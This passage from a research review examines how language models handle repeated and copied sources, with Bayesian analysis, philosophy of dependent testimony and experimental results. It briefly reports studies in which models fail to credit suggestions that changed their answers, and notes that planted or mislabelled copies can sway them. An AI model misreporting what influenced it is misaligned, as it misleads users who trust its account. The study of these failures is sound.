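where precision is the share of flags that are right. With equal costs, the threshold is 0.5, and the best precision that Abbas and colleagues found was 0.45. The detector mainly identifies facts the model had learned, but having learned a fact does not mean using it. Qwen2.5 7B could state 220 of the tested values without any passages, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of them.

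### Asking the model what mattered

A user could ask the model which source made the difference. Naphade tried this with GroupQA, a set of contested yes-or-no questions with about nine documents each. On 200 of the questions, he asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would change its decision the most, then removed each document in turn to check its answer. The model was right on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

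The test is hard because only one document counts as correct, even though several may have almost equal influence. Giving credit for naming the second most influential document would show how serious the errors were.

Newer models also report influence poorly, at least when it comes from the user. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven frontier models factual questions along with a suggested answer, and told them to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. Nine models credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of these cases, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. When accuracy was averaged across the two kinds of suggestion, no model scored above 0.66, where chance is 0.50.

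With retrieved text, a model may make the opposite error and credit a passage that had not affected its answer. The small open model Qwen3-8B tended to do this when Zhou and colleagues gave it long passages arguing for a wrong answer. Training it on the results of removal tests raised its score on these passages from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Training a model to admit the influence in its reasoning did not have the same benefit. In a test with user suggestions, the reasoning scored 0.74, but the final answer, which is the part the user sees, stayed at 0.50.

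### How a citation arises inside a model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the process inside Llama-3.1-8B. They asked simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the network's internal values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. For each copy, they measured how much the model's preference changed between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence.

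No single part of the network controlled citation. Disrupting one component removed more than 60% of the effect, but restoring any one component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. An important early step was matching names, such as "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. Copying the values at the question's "Uganda" from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. The values at the answer itself were not among the most decisive.

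Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies on "shallow heuristics" and can run in parallel with answering. If so, all four Tarnholt pages would pass the name test, whichever one supplied the date. In one intervention, they amplified the citation components by 20%, which restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on answer accuracy. This result supports a partial separation between citing and answering.

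The two processes may still overlap. In a harder test with several documents, amplifying the same components also raised answer accuracy from 55% to 64%. Van Dort and Heuss did not map how the model produces its answers. Their irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so matching names was a good way to tell the documents apart. A document with the right name and the wrong fact would better test whether the model checks anything besides the name.

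### Citation support in commercial products

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) audited conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also tested related models through their APIs. They split the answers into individual claims and used language models to compare each claim with the pages the search returned. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. Other citations in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims.

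For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15% to 20% weren't supported by any returned page. The uncited pages may have influenced the answers, but the audit can't show this because it compared texts and didn't rerun the models without those pages.

Estimates of how often cited pages support a model's claims vary widely, even for one product. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of 98,020 claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which covers medical questions, found that the cited text failed to support 52.9% of the directly cited statements that the researchers could score. The subjects and checking methods differed, so neither figure is a general error rate.

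Neither better sources nor more accurate answers guarantee that citations support a model's claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the quality of a source was largely independent of whether it supported the claim. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the AI company Oumi found that AI Overviews became more accurate with a newer version of Gemini, but that the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

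### Citations and readers' trust

Citations can make an answer more convincing even when they are irrelevant. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which more citations made answers seem more credible, whether or not the citations supported the text.

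Participants who checked the citations reported less trust. Seeing an irrelevant page may have made them more sceptical, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check it. To tell which, a study would need to randomly assign some participants to open the links.

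## When repeated reports count as evidence

The three Tarnholt websites that copied one blog count as a single report in favor of 1921. If three people had each looked up the date in a different record, their agreement would deserve much more confidence. Probability theory shows how much more, so it provides a standard for judging how a model responds to repetition.

### Three reports, independent or copied

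Let H be the claim that the bridge opened in 1921, and R the reports a reader has seen. Bayes' rule gives the odds of H, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

P(H | R) / P(¬H | R) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | ¬H)]

The first factor on the right is the odds of H before the reports. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the reports if H is true divided by their probability if H is false.

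Suppose the reader starts with a probability of 0.1 that 1921 is the right year, or odds of 1/9. Each source gives 1921 with probability 0.8 if it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. One report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds to 4/9, a probability of about 0.31.

With three independent reports, the ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the odds become 64/9 and the probability is about 0.88. If all three reports merely copy one source, they all give 1921 whenever that source does. The probability of seeing all three is then still 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the ratio stays at 4 and the probability at 0.31, as they would with a hundred copies.

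Often a reader doesn't know which reports are copies. Suppose the first report is original and each later one has a 50% chance of being a copy. A copy is certain to repeat the claim, so a later report gives 1921 with these probabilities:

if H is true: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

if H is false: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

Its likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 instead of 4. Three reports together have a ratio of 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, which makes the odds even and the probability 0.5. The same calculation works for other chances of copying:

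| Chance that each later report is a copy | Likelihood ratio of each later report | Probability of 1921 after three reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 2.13 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 1.19 | 0.39 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.31 |

These numbers rest on the assumptions that all the sources are equally reliable, that the reader knows how reliable they are, and that nothing but copying links their mistakes. Two further assumptions are that copiers repeat an earlier report whether or not it is true, and that one later report being a copy doesn't make the other more or less likely to be one. If there were instead a 50% chance that both were copies and a 50% chance that neither was, the result would be 0.41 rather than 0.5.

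The calculation also assumes that the reader didn't choose the sources because they give 1921. A search for "Tarnholt bridge 1921" breaks this assumption. Leaving out contrary reports is a similar mistake. If a source that doesn't give 1921 is treated as denying it, the archive's page has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Including that page lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.64 for three independent reports, and back to 0.1 for three copies.

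The figure of 0.2 for a false report suits a yes-or-no question better than a date, because there are many wrong years and people who make separate mistakes will rarely choose the same one. If a source gave 1921 only 2% of the time when the bridge had opened in another year, a single report of 1921 would have a ratio of 0.8/0.02 = 40. Agreement on a precise detail is therefore strong evidence, provided that the reports are independent.

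If a model's context shows that three pages copied one source, the three should affect its answer no more than one would. If the context doesn't show where the pages got their information, the model can reasonably be somewhat more confident when they agree, so responding to repetition is not necessarily a mistake. But pages with identical wording are probably copies, and a second copy of a document should not change the answer.

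### The Condorcet jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting numbers is the jury theorem of the French mathematician Condorcet, published in 1785. It concerns an odd number n of people who vote on a question with two possible answers, each with the same probability p of being right. If their votes are independent, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. When p is above 0.5, the result rises towards 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. When p is below 0.5, a larger group does worse.

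The theorem depends heavily on independence, which means that, once the right answer is fixed, knowing one person's vote doesn't change the probability of another's. If 51 of the 101 voters always vote together, they decide every result, and the majority is right only 60% of the time.

Frequent agreement between two sources is not enough to show that one copies the other, because independent sources also agree often if both are reliable. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, points out that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time.

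Barnett also describes Dawn, who asks three friends to solve a logic problem and adopts the most popular answer. The friends work separately, so Dawn may be more reliable than any of them. But her answer adds nothing for someone who has already seen the other three. Similarly, a web article that only reports the majority view of other pages adds nothing when those pages are already in the model's context.

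### Why another believer may add nothing

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree. One strategy is to count how many other experts agree with each, but Goldman gives two cases where greater numbers add no evidence. In the first, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but a thousand of them provide no more evidence than he does alone. The second is a rumour, which doesn't become more credible when more people repeat it uncritically.

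Goldman supports this with the same form of Bayes' rule. Let X and Y stand for the facts that two experts believe H. The likelihood ratio for both together is

P(X, Y | H) / P(X, Y | ¬H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | ¬H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, ¬H)]

The first factor is the evidence from X alone, and the second is the evidence Y adds. If Y blindly follows X, Y believes H whenever X does, so the second factor is 1/1 and Y adds no evidence.

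This holds even if the follower doesn't always obey. If Y follows X 40% of the time, whether or not X is right, the factor is 0.4/0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Barnett's example is a student who rolls a die, copies a classmate's answer on a one to five, and gives the opposite answer on a six. The student is usually right if the classmate is, but the only new thing in his answer is the result of the die. A website that copies the blog with occasional random typos is similar, though finding the original afterwards can still be useful because it doesn't have those typos.

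For Y's agreement to add evidence, Goldman requires only that

P(Y | X, H) > P(Y | X, ¬H)

In other words, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, but Y need not be completely independent of X. The later reports in the 50% example meet this condition, because they agree with probability 0.9 when X is right and 0.6 when X is wrong. Y might have investigated separately, as when two people witness the same event. Or Y might have listened to X's reasons, looked for objections that X had missed, and found that none succeeded.

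A smaller group can therefore have the better case. With the reliability figures used above, two independent reports for 1911 outweigh any number of pure copies of one report for 1921. Goldman argues that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice would not have to side with the creationists, who he thinks depend more on their leaders' opinions.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts are independent until they have evidence otherwise, and so may treat the number of experts who agree as evidence. This assumption is safer in some settings than in others. Goldman allows that scientists may deserve a presumption of partial independence because they have reason to criticize each other. The presumption should be weaker for websites that reuse each other's text.

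### Copiers who check or choose

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) disputes the principle behind Goldman's argument. He accepts that siding with the larger number of people is often a bad idea, but denies that a completely dependent opinion never adds anything. In their overview of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt explain his example of people who believe whatever a certain meteorologist forecasts. These people may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging meteorologists. If sensible people who know her record rely on her, a stranger has more reason to believe her forecast.

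Suppose, for example, that the Tarnholt blog is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful blog reports 1921 with probability 0.9 if that date is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. For a careless blog, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. These average 0.8 and 0.2, so the blog's report alone puts the probability of 1921 at 0.31, as before. Suppose a website then copies the date without checking it, but copies only from careful blogs. Its copy shows that the blog is careful, which raises the blog's likelihood ratio from 4 to 9 and the probability of 1921 to 0.5.

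This case meets Goldman's condition, because the website is more likely to repeat the date if the date is right (0.56) than if it is wrong (0.25). Coady's example is therefore a counterexample to the rule of ignoring everyone who defers to a source, but not to Goldman's condition. How much evidence the repetition adds also depends on how the copier chose the source. If the website's editor took the date from the first search result, the copy is better evidence of the blog's ranking than of its reliability.

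Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. Barnett introduces her argument with a logic exam in which Anna gives one answer and Beth and Chad give another, but Chad has copied from Beth. For Lackey, whether Chad's agreement adds support depends on whether he used any judgment. If he assessed Beth's reliability and watched for signs of error, she calls his dependence autonomous and holds that his agreement adds support. If he merely repeated Beth's answer, it adds none, but Lackey argues that he was then not forming beliefs rationally and so was not Beth's equal as a thinker. The principle she was attacking concerns disagreements between equals, so it doesn't cover that case. She concludes that the principle is false for the cases it does cover.

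Counting repeated reports as evidence is easier to defend when they depend only partly on the same source. Alves and Posselt give the example of two experts who separately read the same new book and come to believe its claim. Both depend on the book, but each has also judged the claim using their own expertise, so a novice learns more from both than from one. Similarly, two engineers who accepted the book's date for the Tarnholt bridge after comparing it with the style of construction would both add evidence.

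Barnett defends the principle by changing the test for dependence. He asks whether someone could have predicted, before learning the answers, that the two people would agree. If Chad always copies Beth, even after looking over her answers, their agreement was certain and his answer adds nothing. If he would have corrected half of her mistakes, their agreement was not certain, so it is evidence. In the bridge example, a report from a copier who catches half of all false dates and never rejects a true one has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5 = 2. The blog and this copier together raise the probability of 1921 to 0.47.

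The same test applies to a copier who chooses a source. Chad's decision to copy Beth shows an observer that he thinks well of her, but his copied answer adds nothing if the observer already knew that. Barnett imagines that Chad vouches for Beth but is ill on the day of the exam. His good opinion of her counts just as much as if he had turned up and copied.

Lackey, Goldman and Barnett agree that blind copying adds no evidence and that a copier who checks can add some. They disagree mainly about whether a copier who checks should still be called completely dependent. For a retrieval system, the harder problem is finding out which kind of copier wrote a page, because a web page rarely shows whether its author checked the date before repeating it.

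### Independent reports can share an error

People can make the same mistake without copying each other. Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chicken's sex, one based on its head movements and the other on its walk. Each is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. One person uses the first method and judges a chicken to be female, while millions use the second and judge it to be male. An observer should consider the two answers equally likely, because everyone using the second method was bound to reach the same answer, so their millions of judgments count as only one piece of evidence.

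In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes between deciding autonomously and having a different perspective, and argues that both kinds of independence are valuable in a group of experts. The millions in Barnett's example decide autonomously but don't have different perspectives.

Reports gathered separately can still share an error. Suppose a plaque in Tarnholt gives 1921, the year the council renamed a bridge, and three journalists visit on different days and each take the bridge's date from it. The misleading plaque explains all three reports. If there is even a 10% chance of such a shared error when the claim is false, the reports' combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.1 = 10. If the claim's initial probability is 0.1, no number of reports could then raise it above 0.53.

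A claim that spreads by copying can still be true. Suppose a news agency would report a claim with probability 0.99 if it were true and 0.01 if it were false. Three copies of that report count as one, with a likelihood ratio of 99, which is still stronger evidence than the three independent reports with a combined ratio of 64. Weighing repeated reports therefore requires judging both whether they are independent and how reliable each source is.

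### How much news is copied

Journalists often follow a two-source rule, which counts independent sources rather than publications. The difference matters because outlets share so much of their news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), a preprint that also tests how language models respond to copies, measured this sharing in 200,000 English articles from 6,877 outlets. The articles were drawn at random from the years 2017 to 2019 in CC-News, a large collection of online news.

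Their program compared the first 2,000 characters of each article. It counted two articles from different outlets as near-copies if an estimated 60% or more of the distinct five-word sequences in the two texts appeared in both. It found a near-copy at another outlet for 37,705 articles, or 18.9%. These formed 12,243 groups, of which 7,550 involved only two outlets and 165 involved more than ten.

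Metales and colleagues describe 18.9% as a lower bound. Their sample held only about 28% of the collection, so many copies had no counterpart in it, and the method misses thoroughly reworded articles. But some of the matches were false. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 27 shared only standard text, such as a login page or paywall notice. Removing such text before the comparison eliminated most of these errors and left the overall figure at 18.9%, so false matches probably don't account for much of it.

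The labels also show why outlets publish the same text:

| Reason for the match | Meaning | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wire copy | Both outlets ran the same news-agency story | 52 |
| Shared ownership | Outlets in one media group shared an article | 40 |
| Syndication | An outlet licensed material from a source other than a news agency, such as a columnist | 22 |
| Press release | Both outlets reproduced the same statement | 8 |
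| Aggregation | One outlet republished another's article | 1 |
| False match | The articles had only standard text in common or told different stories | 27 |

A reader may recognize wire copy from the agency's name at the top. Shared ownership is harder to see, because two local papers with different names and web addresses can belong to one company. In this sample, shared ownership and syndication together were slightly more common than wire copy.

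The proportions are only approximate. An AI assistant drafted the labels from each article's title and first 1,500 characters, and it could see the program's similarity score, which may have influenced its judgment. The full set had 300 pairs, including 150 unmatched pairs for comparison. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 of the 300 without seeing the draft labels, the scores or each other's answers. They agreed in all 100 pairs on whether one article depended on the other or both on a common source, but they chose the same label in only 84. Seven of the 16 disagreements were between wire copy and shared ownership, which can overlap when papers in one group all carry the same agency story. Nobody outside the study has checked the labels.

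Even articles with little wording in common often share a source. Metales and colleagues selected 250 pairs of articles with similar titles and several of the same names, published at most a day apart, but with little matching text. The two labellers agreed that 100 pairs were independent reports of the same event and that 63 came from the same source, so 39% of these 163 pairs were not independent. Because the researchers chose the pairs for their similarity, the sample is closer to what a search engine returns for a question about one event than to news in general, and the 39% is not an estimate for all news.

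Journalists who rewrite an agency story or press release usually add names and figures of their own. An article can therefore repeat one claim from elsewhere and be the original source for another. For example, a reporter might take the Tarnholt bridge's opening date from a press release and then interview the builder's granddaughter about who designed it.

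## How repetition changes a model's answer

The three websites that copied the Tarnholt blog should count for about as much as the blog alone. To find out how much they count for in practice, experimenters repeat a claim in a model's context and measure how far the answer moves. They do this in four ways, which would justify different changes in belief:

| Manipulation | Tarnholt example | Extra support for 1921 |
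|---|---|---|
| Same text, same source | The blog's page appears three times | None |
| Same text, several outlets | Three websites carry the blog's paragraph word for word | Little or none, since they probably copied it |
| Paraphrases of one document | Three websites each reword the blog's paragraph | None if the reader knows this, some if the reports could be separate |
| Distinct documents | A newspaper, an engineer's diary and the council's minutes all give 1921 | Potentially a lot, if their authors gathered the date separately |

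Early work did not separate majority bias, a shift towards the claim that more sources assert, from repetition bias, a shift towards a claim only because it appears more often. Xie et al. and *Tug-of-war between knowledge* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) both found that models tend to follow the majority when documents disagree. But another document on one side usually adds both a source and a repetition of the claim, so either bias could explain the shift.

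### Repetition without a majority

Schuster and colleagues separated the two biases in a further test of their 13 models. They set a government agency, the type of source the models had favoured most, against social media users, the type they had favoured least. The agency's table gave one value and the users' table another. The experimenters then varied the number of users and the number of times their table appeared:

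| Support for the users' value | Users | Copies of the table | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| One user, same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |

The shift is the change in source preference compared with one user and one table. Showing one user's table twice produced a shift of 30.0 points, which cannot come from a majority because there was still only one source on each side. When two users gave the same table, they outnumbered the agency, but the models still favoured the agency. Attributing the second copy to a new user added only about four points compared with attributing both copies to the same user.

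The two arrangements with two users contain the same information, so a reader who counted sources would treat them alike, but the models responded to them very differently. Part of the reason may be that a second username in a heading is only a few tokens long and easy to overlook, whereas a second table takes up many lines. The test may therefore understate majority bias in ordinary retrieval, where each source has its own document. An overlooked username would not explain why repeating one user's table had such a large effect.

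Repeating a table with no source also reversed the models' preference for named sources. For Gemma-3 4B, repetition shifted the preference by 45.9 points, more than the 29.6-point advantage of a government source. The effect was strongest when neither table had a source, so a named source still weakens it somewhat.

As in the earlier tests, the models chose without reasoning step by step. The repeated tables were also identical. A real system could easily delete exact duplicates before the model processed them, but reworded copies are harder to remove.

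### Paraphrases against distinct documents

Naphade compared paraphrases with distinct documents using GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents. He also used it to test whether models can identify their most influential source. GPT-4o wrote the questions. For each one, Naphade searched Google for the claim and its negation, had two models label which side each result supported, and kept the most relevant paragraph of each page. He did not give the tested models web addresses or dates.

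He first recorded a model's answer without documents, then added documents that opposed it. These were different web pages in one condition and rewordings of a single page in the other. A "flip" is a change in the model's answer, and the threshold is the average number of documents needed to cause one.

| Model | Flips, distinct documents | Flips, paraphrases | Threshold, distinct documents | Threshold, paraphrases |
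|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 "FL" (probably Flash-Lite) | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

In all four models, paraphrases of one page changed more answers than separate pages did. Naphade averaged the results over 200 questions, so the differences are about 13 to 24 questions per model. That is a small sample for any one model, but chance is a less likely explanation because all four showed the same pattern.

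The paraphrases may also have outnumbered the distinct documents on some questions. The test allowed up to ten documents, and a language model can keep producing paraphrases, but GroupQA averages fewer than five documents on each side of a question. The quality of the paraphrased page could also matter. If it made a good argument, every paraphrase repeated it, whereas a set of different pages would include some weak arguments.

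On average, it took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases to change a model's answer. But this average covers only the questions on which the answer changed, and paraphrases changed the answer on more questions. If the answers to those additional questions were harder to change, they would raise the average for paraphrases. The evidence from Llama-3.1-70B is more direct. With one or two documents, distinct ones changed more answers, and paraphrases overtook them only as the number of documents grew.

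Naphade then started from a balanced context, with one document for "yes" and one for "no". Models changed their answers less often and needed more evidence to do so. In Llama-3.1-70B, the effect of adding paraphrases diminished faster than the effect of adding distinct documents. The smaller models did not follow this pattern consistently, and in some of their tests paraphrases still had the larger effect.

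This matters for the Tarnholt question because the archive's page is an opposing document. If the search had dropped it, only the model's parametric knowledge would count against three rewordings of the blog. Keeping the archive's page in the context should make the model less likely to change its answer, but GroupQA does not show that a small model would then discount the rewordings.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average. However, the models reasoned after they had given an answer, so they may have been justifying it. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason before they answer.

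### When nothing contradicts the repeated fact

Repetition has much less effect when the context contains only one answer. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman, 2026) tested four small models on 1,900 questions about fictional events, with up to five documents in the context. Every document supported the correct answer, so a wrong answer meant that the model had failed to extract the fact, not that it had followed a conflicting source.

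| Documents in the context | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 53.2% | 69.6% | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| Five identical copies | 52.5% | 66.3% | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five paraphrases | 56.7% | 67.3% | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Five distinct documents | 77.2% | 86.9% | 87.8% | 80.1% |

Five copies of a document were no better than one. Paraphrases helped only the smallest of the four models, while distinct documents, each from a different genre such as news, a blog or an encyclopedia, helped all of them.

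Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to the diversity of genres rather than better information. They repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer in its exact words or close to them. Accuracy still rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five distinct ones. The gain on these questions therefore can't come from documents that state the answer nearly word for word, but a document can explain a fact more clearly without using those words.

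The same study's comparison of genres suggests that clarity was important, and much of the benefit of diversity may have been a better chance of including one clear document. When the models had one document, they answered 80.4% of questions correctly from encyclopedia articles and 53.2% from social media posts. A set of five distinct documents always included an encyclopedia article. With an encyclopedia article alone, Gemma 3 12B answered 82.4% correctly, slightly more than with all five genres together, though on a somewhat different set of questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.6% correctly with the article alone, close to its 87.8% with all five.

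The test also suggests another explanation for the early lead of distinct documents in GroupQA. Every model gave fewer correct answers with a single paraphrased document than with the original, by 2 to 6 percentage points. Rewording can therefore make a document less useful, so Naphade's first paraphrase may have been weaker than the page it came from.

The two sets of results are consistent. A second copy can affect which of two answers a model chooses, even though it does not help the model find an answer.

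### Copies from one outlet and from several

A model may also have to decide whether to believe a single claim when there is no competing claim. Metales and colleagues tested this by using four models as fact-checkers. Each claim was one sentence about an invented person, such as that he was born in Lima. The model received reports, each giving an invented outlet's name and the claim, then answered "True" or "False".

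The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted. The copies had identical wording, and each came from a different outlet unless the table lists only one.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
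| Five copies | 55% | 78% | 100% | 86% |
| Ten copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Three copies from different outlets had a large effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4. In Llama 3.2, 52 of the 80 claims changed from rejected to accepted, and none changed the other way. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly everything after one report, so copies could hardly raise its acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant.

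The single-outlet row separates the effect of repetition from the effect of multiple outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so its rise to 71% depended on the copies naming three different outlets. In phi4, repetition alone raised acceptance from 21% to 62%, and different outlets raised it further. Repetition from one outlet had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

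This result differs from the table test, in which Llama 3.2 3B and all the other models favoured a table that one source repeated. In that test, a model had to choose between two values and could pick the repeated one even if it had no reason to believe either, whereas in this experiment it could reject the claim outright. The version of Llama used here was also compressed to run on an ordinary computer, which can change a model's behaviour.

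Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop from 90% to 50%, because phi4 accepted 93% when three copies were mixed with seven reports about other people. Llama 3.2 fell to 40% in that test, so prompt length may explain its drop. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies ran past the length limit before reaching a verdict, but excluding these raises its figure only to 61%. The experiment doesn't show that phi4's answers changed because ten identical reports seemed suspicious, as they might to a person.

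Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, and significantly fewer when they were identical copies. This is the right direction, since identical wording is a sign of copying, but it is weak evidence that the model can recognize independent reports, because each report was one sentence and only the wording differed. Llama 3.2 did the opposite and accepted more claims when the reports were identical.

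The models therefore have no common response to repetition. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that an earlier finding, that a language model rates repeated statements as truer, came from a single model that is now deprecated. Its own tests of several models in simulated social media found that the effect depends on the model.

### How forced answers and invented facts affect the results

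The models had no way to verify claims about the invented people, and they accepted true and false ones at nearly the same rates. "I don't know" would often have been the best answer, so Metales and colleagues repeated some conditions with "Unsure" as a third option.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have to choose between true and false, it looked more cautious but also more sensitive to copies. It accepted 11% of the false claims after one report and 59% after three copies, compared with 64% and 76% under the forced choice. The forced choice had hidden most of the effect of repetition because the model already answered "True" so often after one report. When the three reports were worded differently, it accepted all of the false claims. phi4 went from 33% after one report to 96% after three copies, so forcing an answer did not create the effect in either model.

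Models are probably easier to persuade about invented facts than about familiar subjects. Metales and colleagues also tested false claims that contradicted well-known facts. Three copies of a claim raised acceptance from 7% to 24% in phi4, from 6% to 31% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 16% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Parametric knowledge considerably reduced acceptance of false claims, but it also made models resist correct ones. When the claim was a legitimate update to an old fact, three copies raised phi4's acceptance only from 5% to 20%.

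An obscure local fact is more like a fact about the invented people. Most models would have learned little in training about when a small town's bridge opened, so the number of retrieved pages giving 1921 could strongly influence the answer.

### Telling a model that reports share a source

If a model overcounts copies because it fails to identify them as copies, labeling them should help. Metales and colleagues labeled the three copies with a note that they were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. In another version, they replaced the note with a table that listed the same original story next to every outlet, without instructions on what to do about it. A third version had a false note describing the copies as independent.

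| Three copies with | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added information | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| A note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| A table of original sources | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| A false note that they are independent | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% |

According to the probability calculation, a model given a note that three reports are copies should answer as it would after one report. None of the four models did. The note did not significantly change the answers of Llama 3.2 and phi4, which still accepted far more claims than after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell from 76% to zero with the note, below the 64% it accepted after one report without a note. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person.

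Part of this overreaction comes from the forced choice. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer "Unsure", it did so for 100% of claims with the note, compared with 89% after one report. In that format, the note nearly cancelled the effect of the copies, and "Unsure" is a sensible answer to one unverified report.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also lowered its confidence more readily than it raised it. The false note about independence had no significant effect on any model. But when Metales and colleagues described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. This tendency protects against planted copies, but someone could exploit it by falsely labelling independent reports as copies.

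The models accepted the identical reports less often when they came from Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News than when they came from invented outlets. With the well-known names, acceptance was 55% in phi4 and 50% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models may have treated the matching reports as implausible, because three rival organizations rarely publish the same sentence.

Other work also finds that models respond to information about shared sources, but not always correctly. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most of the models it tested are sensitive to some forms of dependence. It also found that a message's claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing in the context verifies that origin.

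### Newer models and partly dependent reports

The experiments above used models older than the leading systems of late 2026. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested four recent models: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They used a numerical problem with an exact solution instead of web pages. Two sources each issued three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The models had to state the probability that the answer was yes.

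The experimenters varied δ, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At δ = 0, the reports err independently even though they carry the same source's name. At δ = 1, they are pure copies. The prompt gave the models the information they needed to calculate the answer. If the two possibilities are equally likely at first and one source's three reports agree, the correct probabilities are:

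| δ | Value of three agreeing reports | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

Shao and colleagues compared the models' answers with and without an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. They measured error as the average squared distance from the exact probability. At δ = 0, the instruction is bad advice because it discards four useful reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 cases, and their error rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical mistake of about 21 percentage points.

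A perfect reasoner who obeyed the instruction would have had the same error, so these two models' answers without the instruction must have been almost exact. The models did much better than Llama 3.2 or phi4 did with copies, but this result does not test whether a model discounts copies, because at δ = 0 the right method is to count every report in full.

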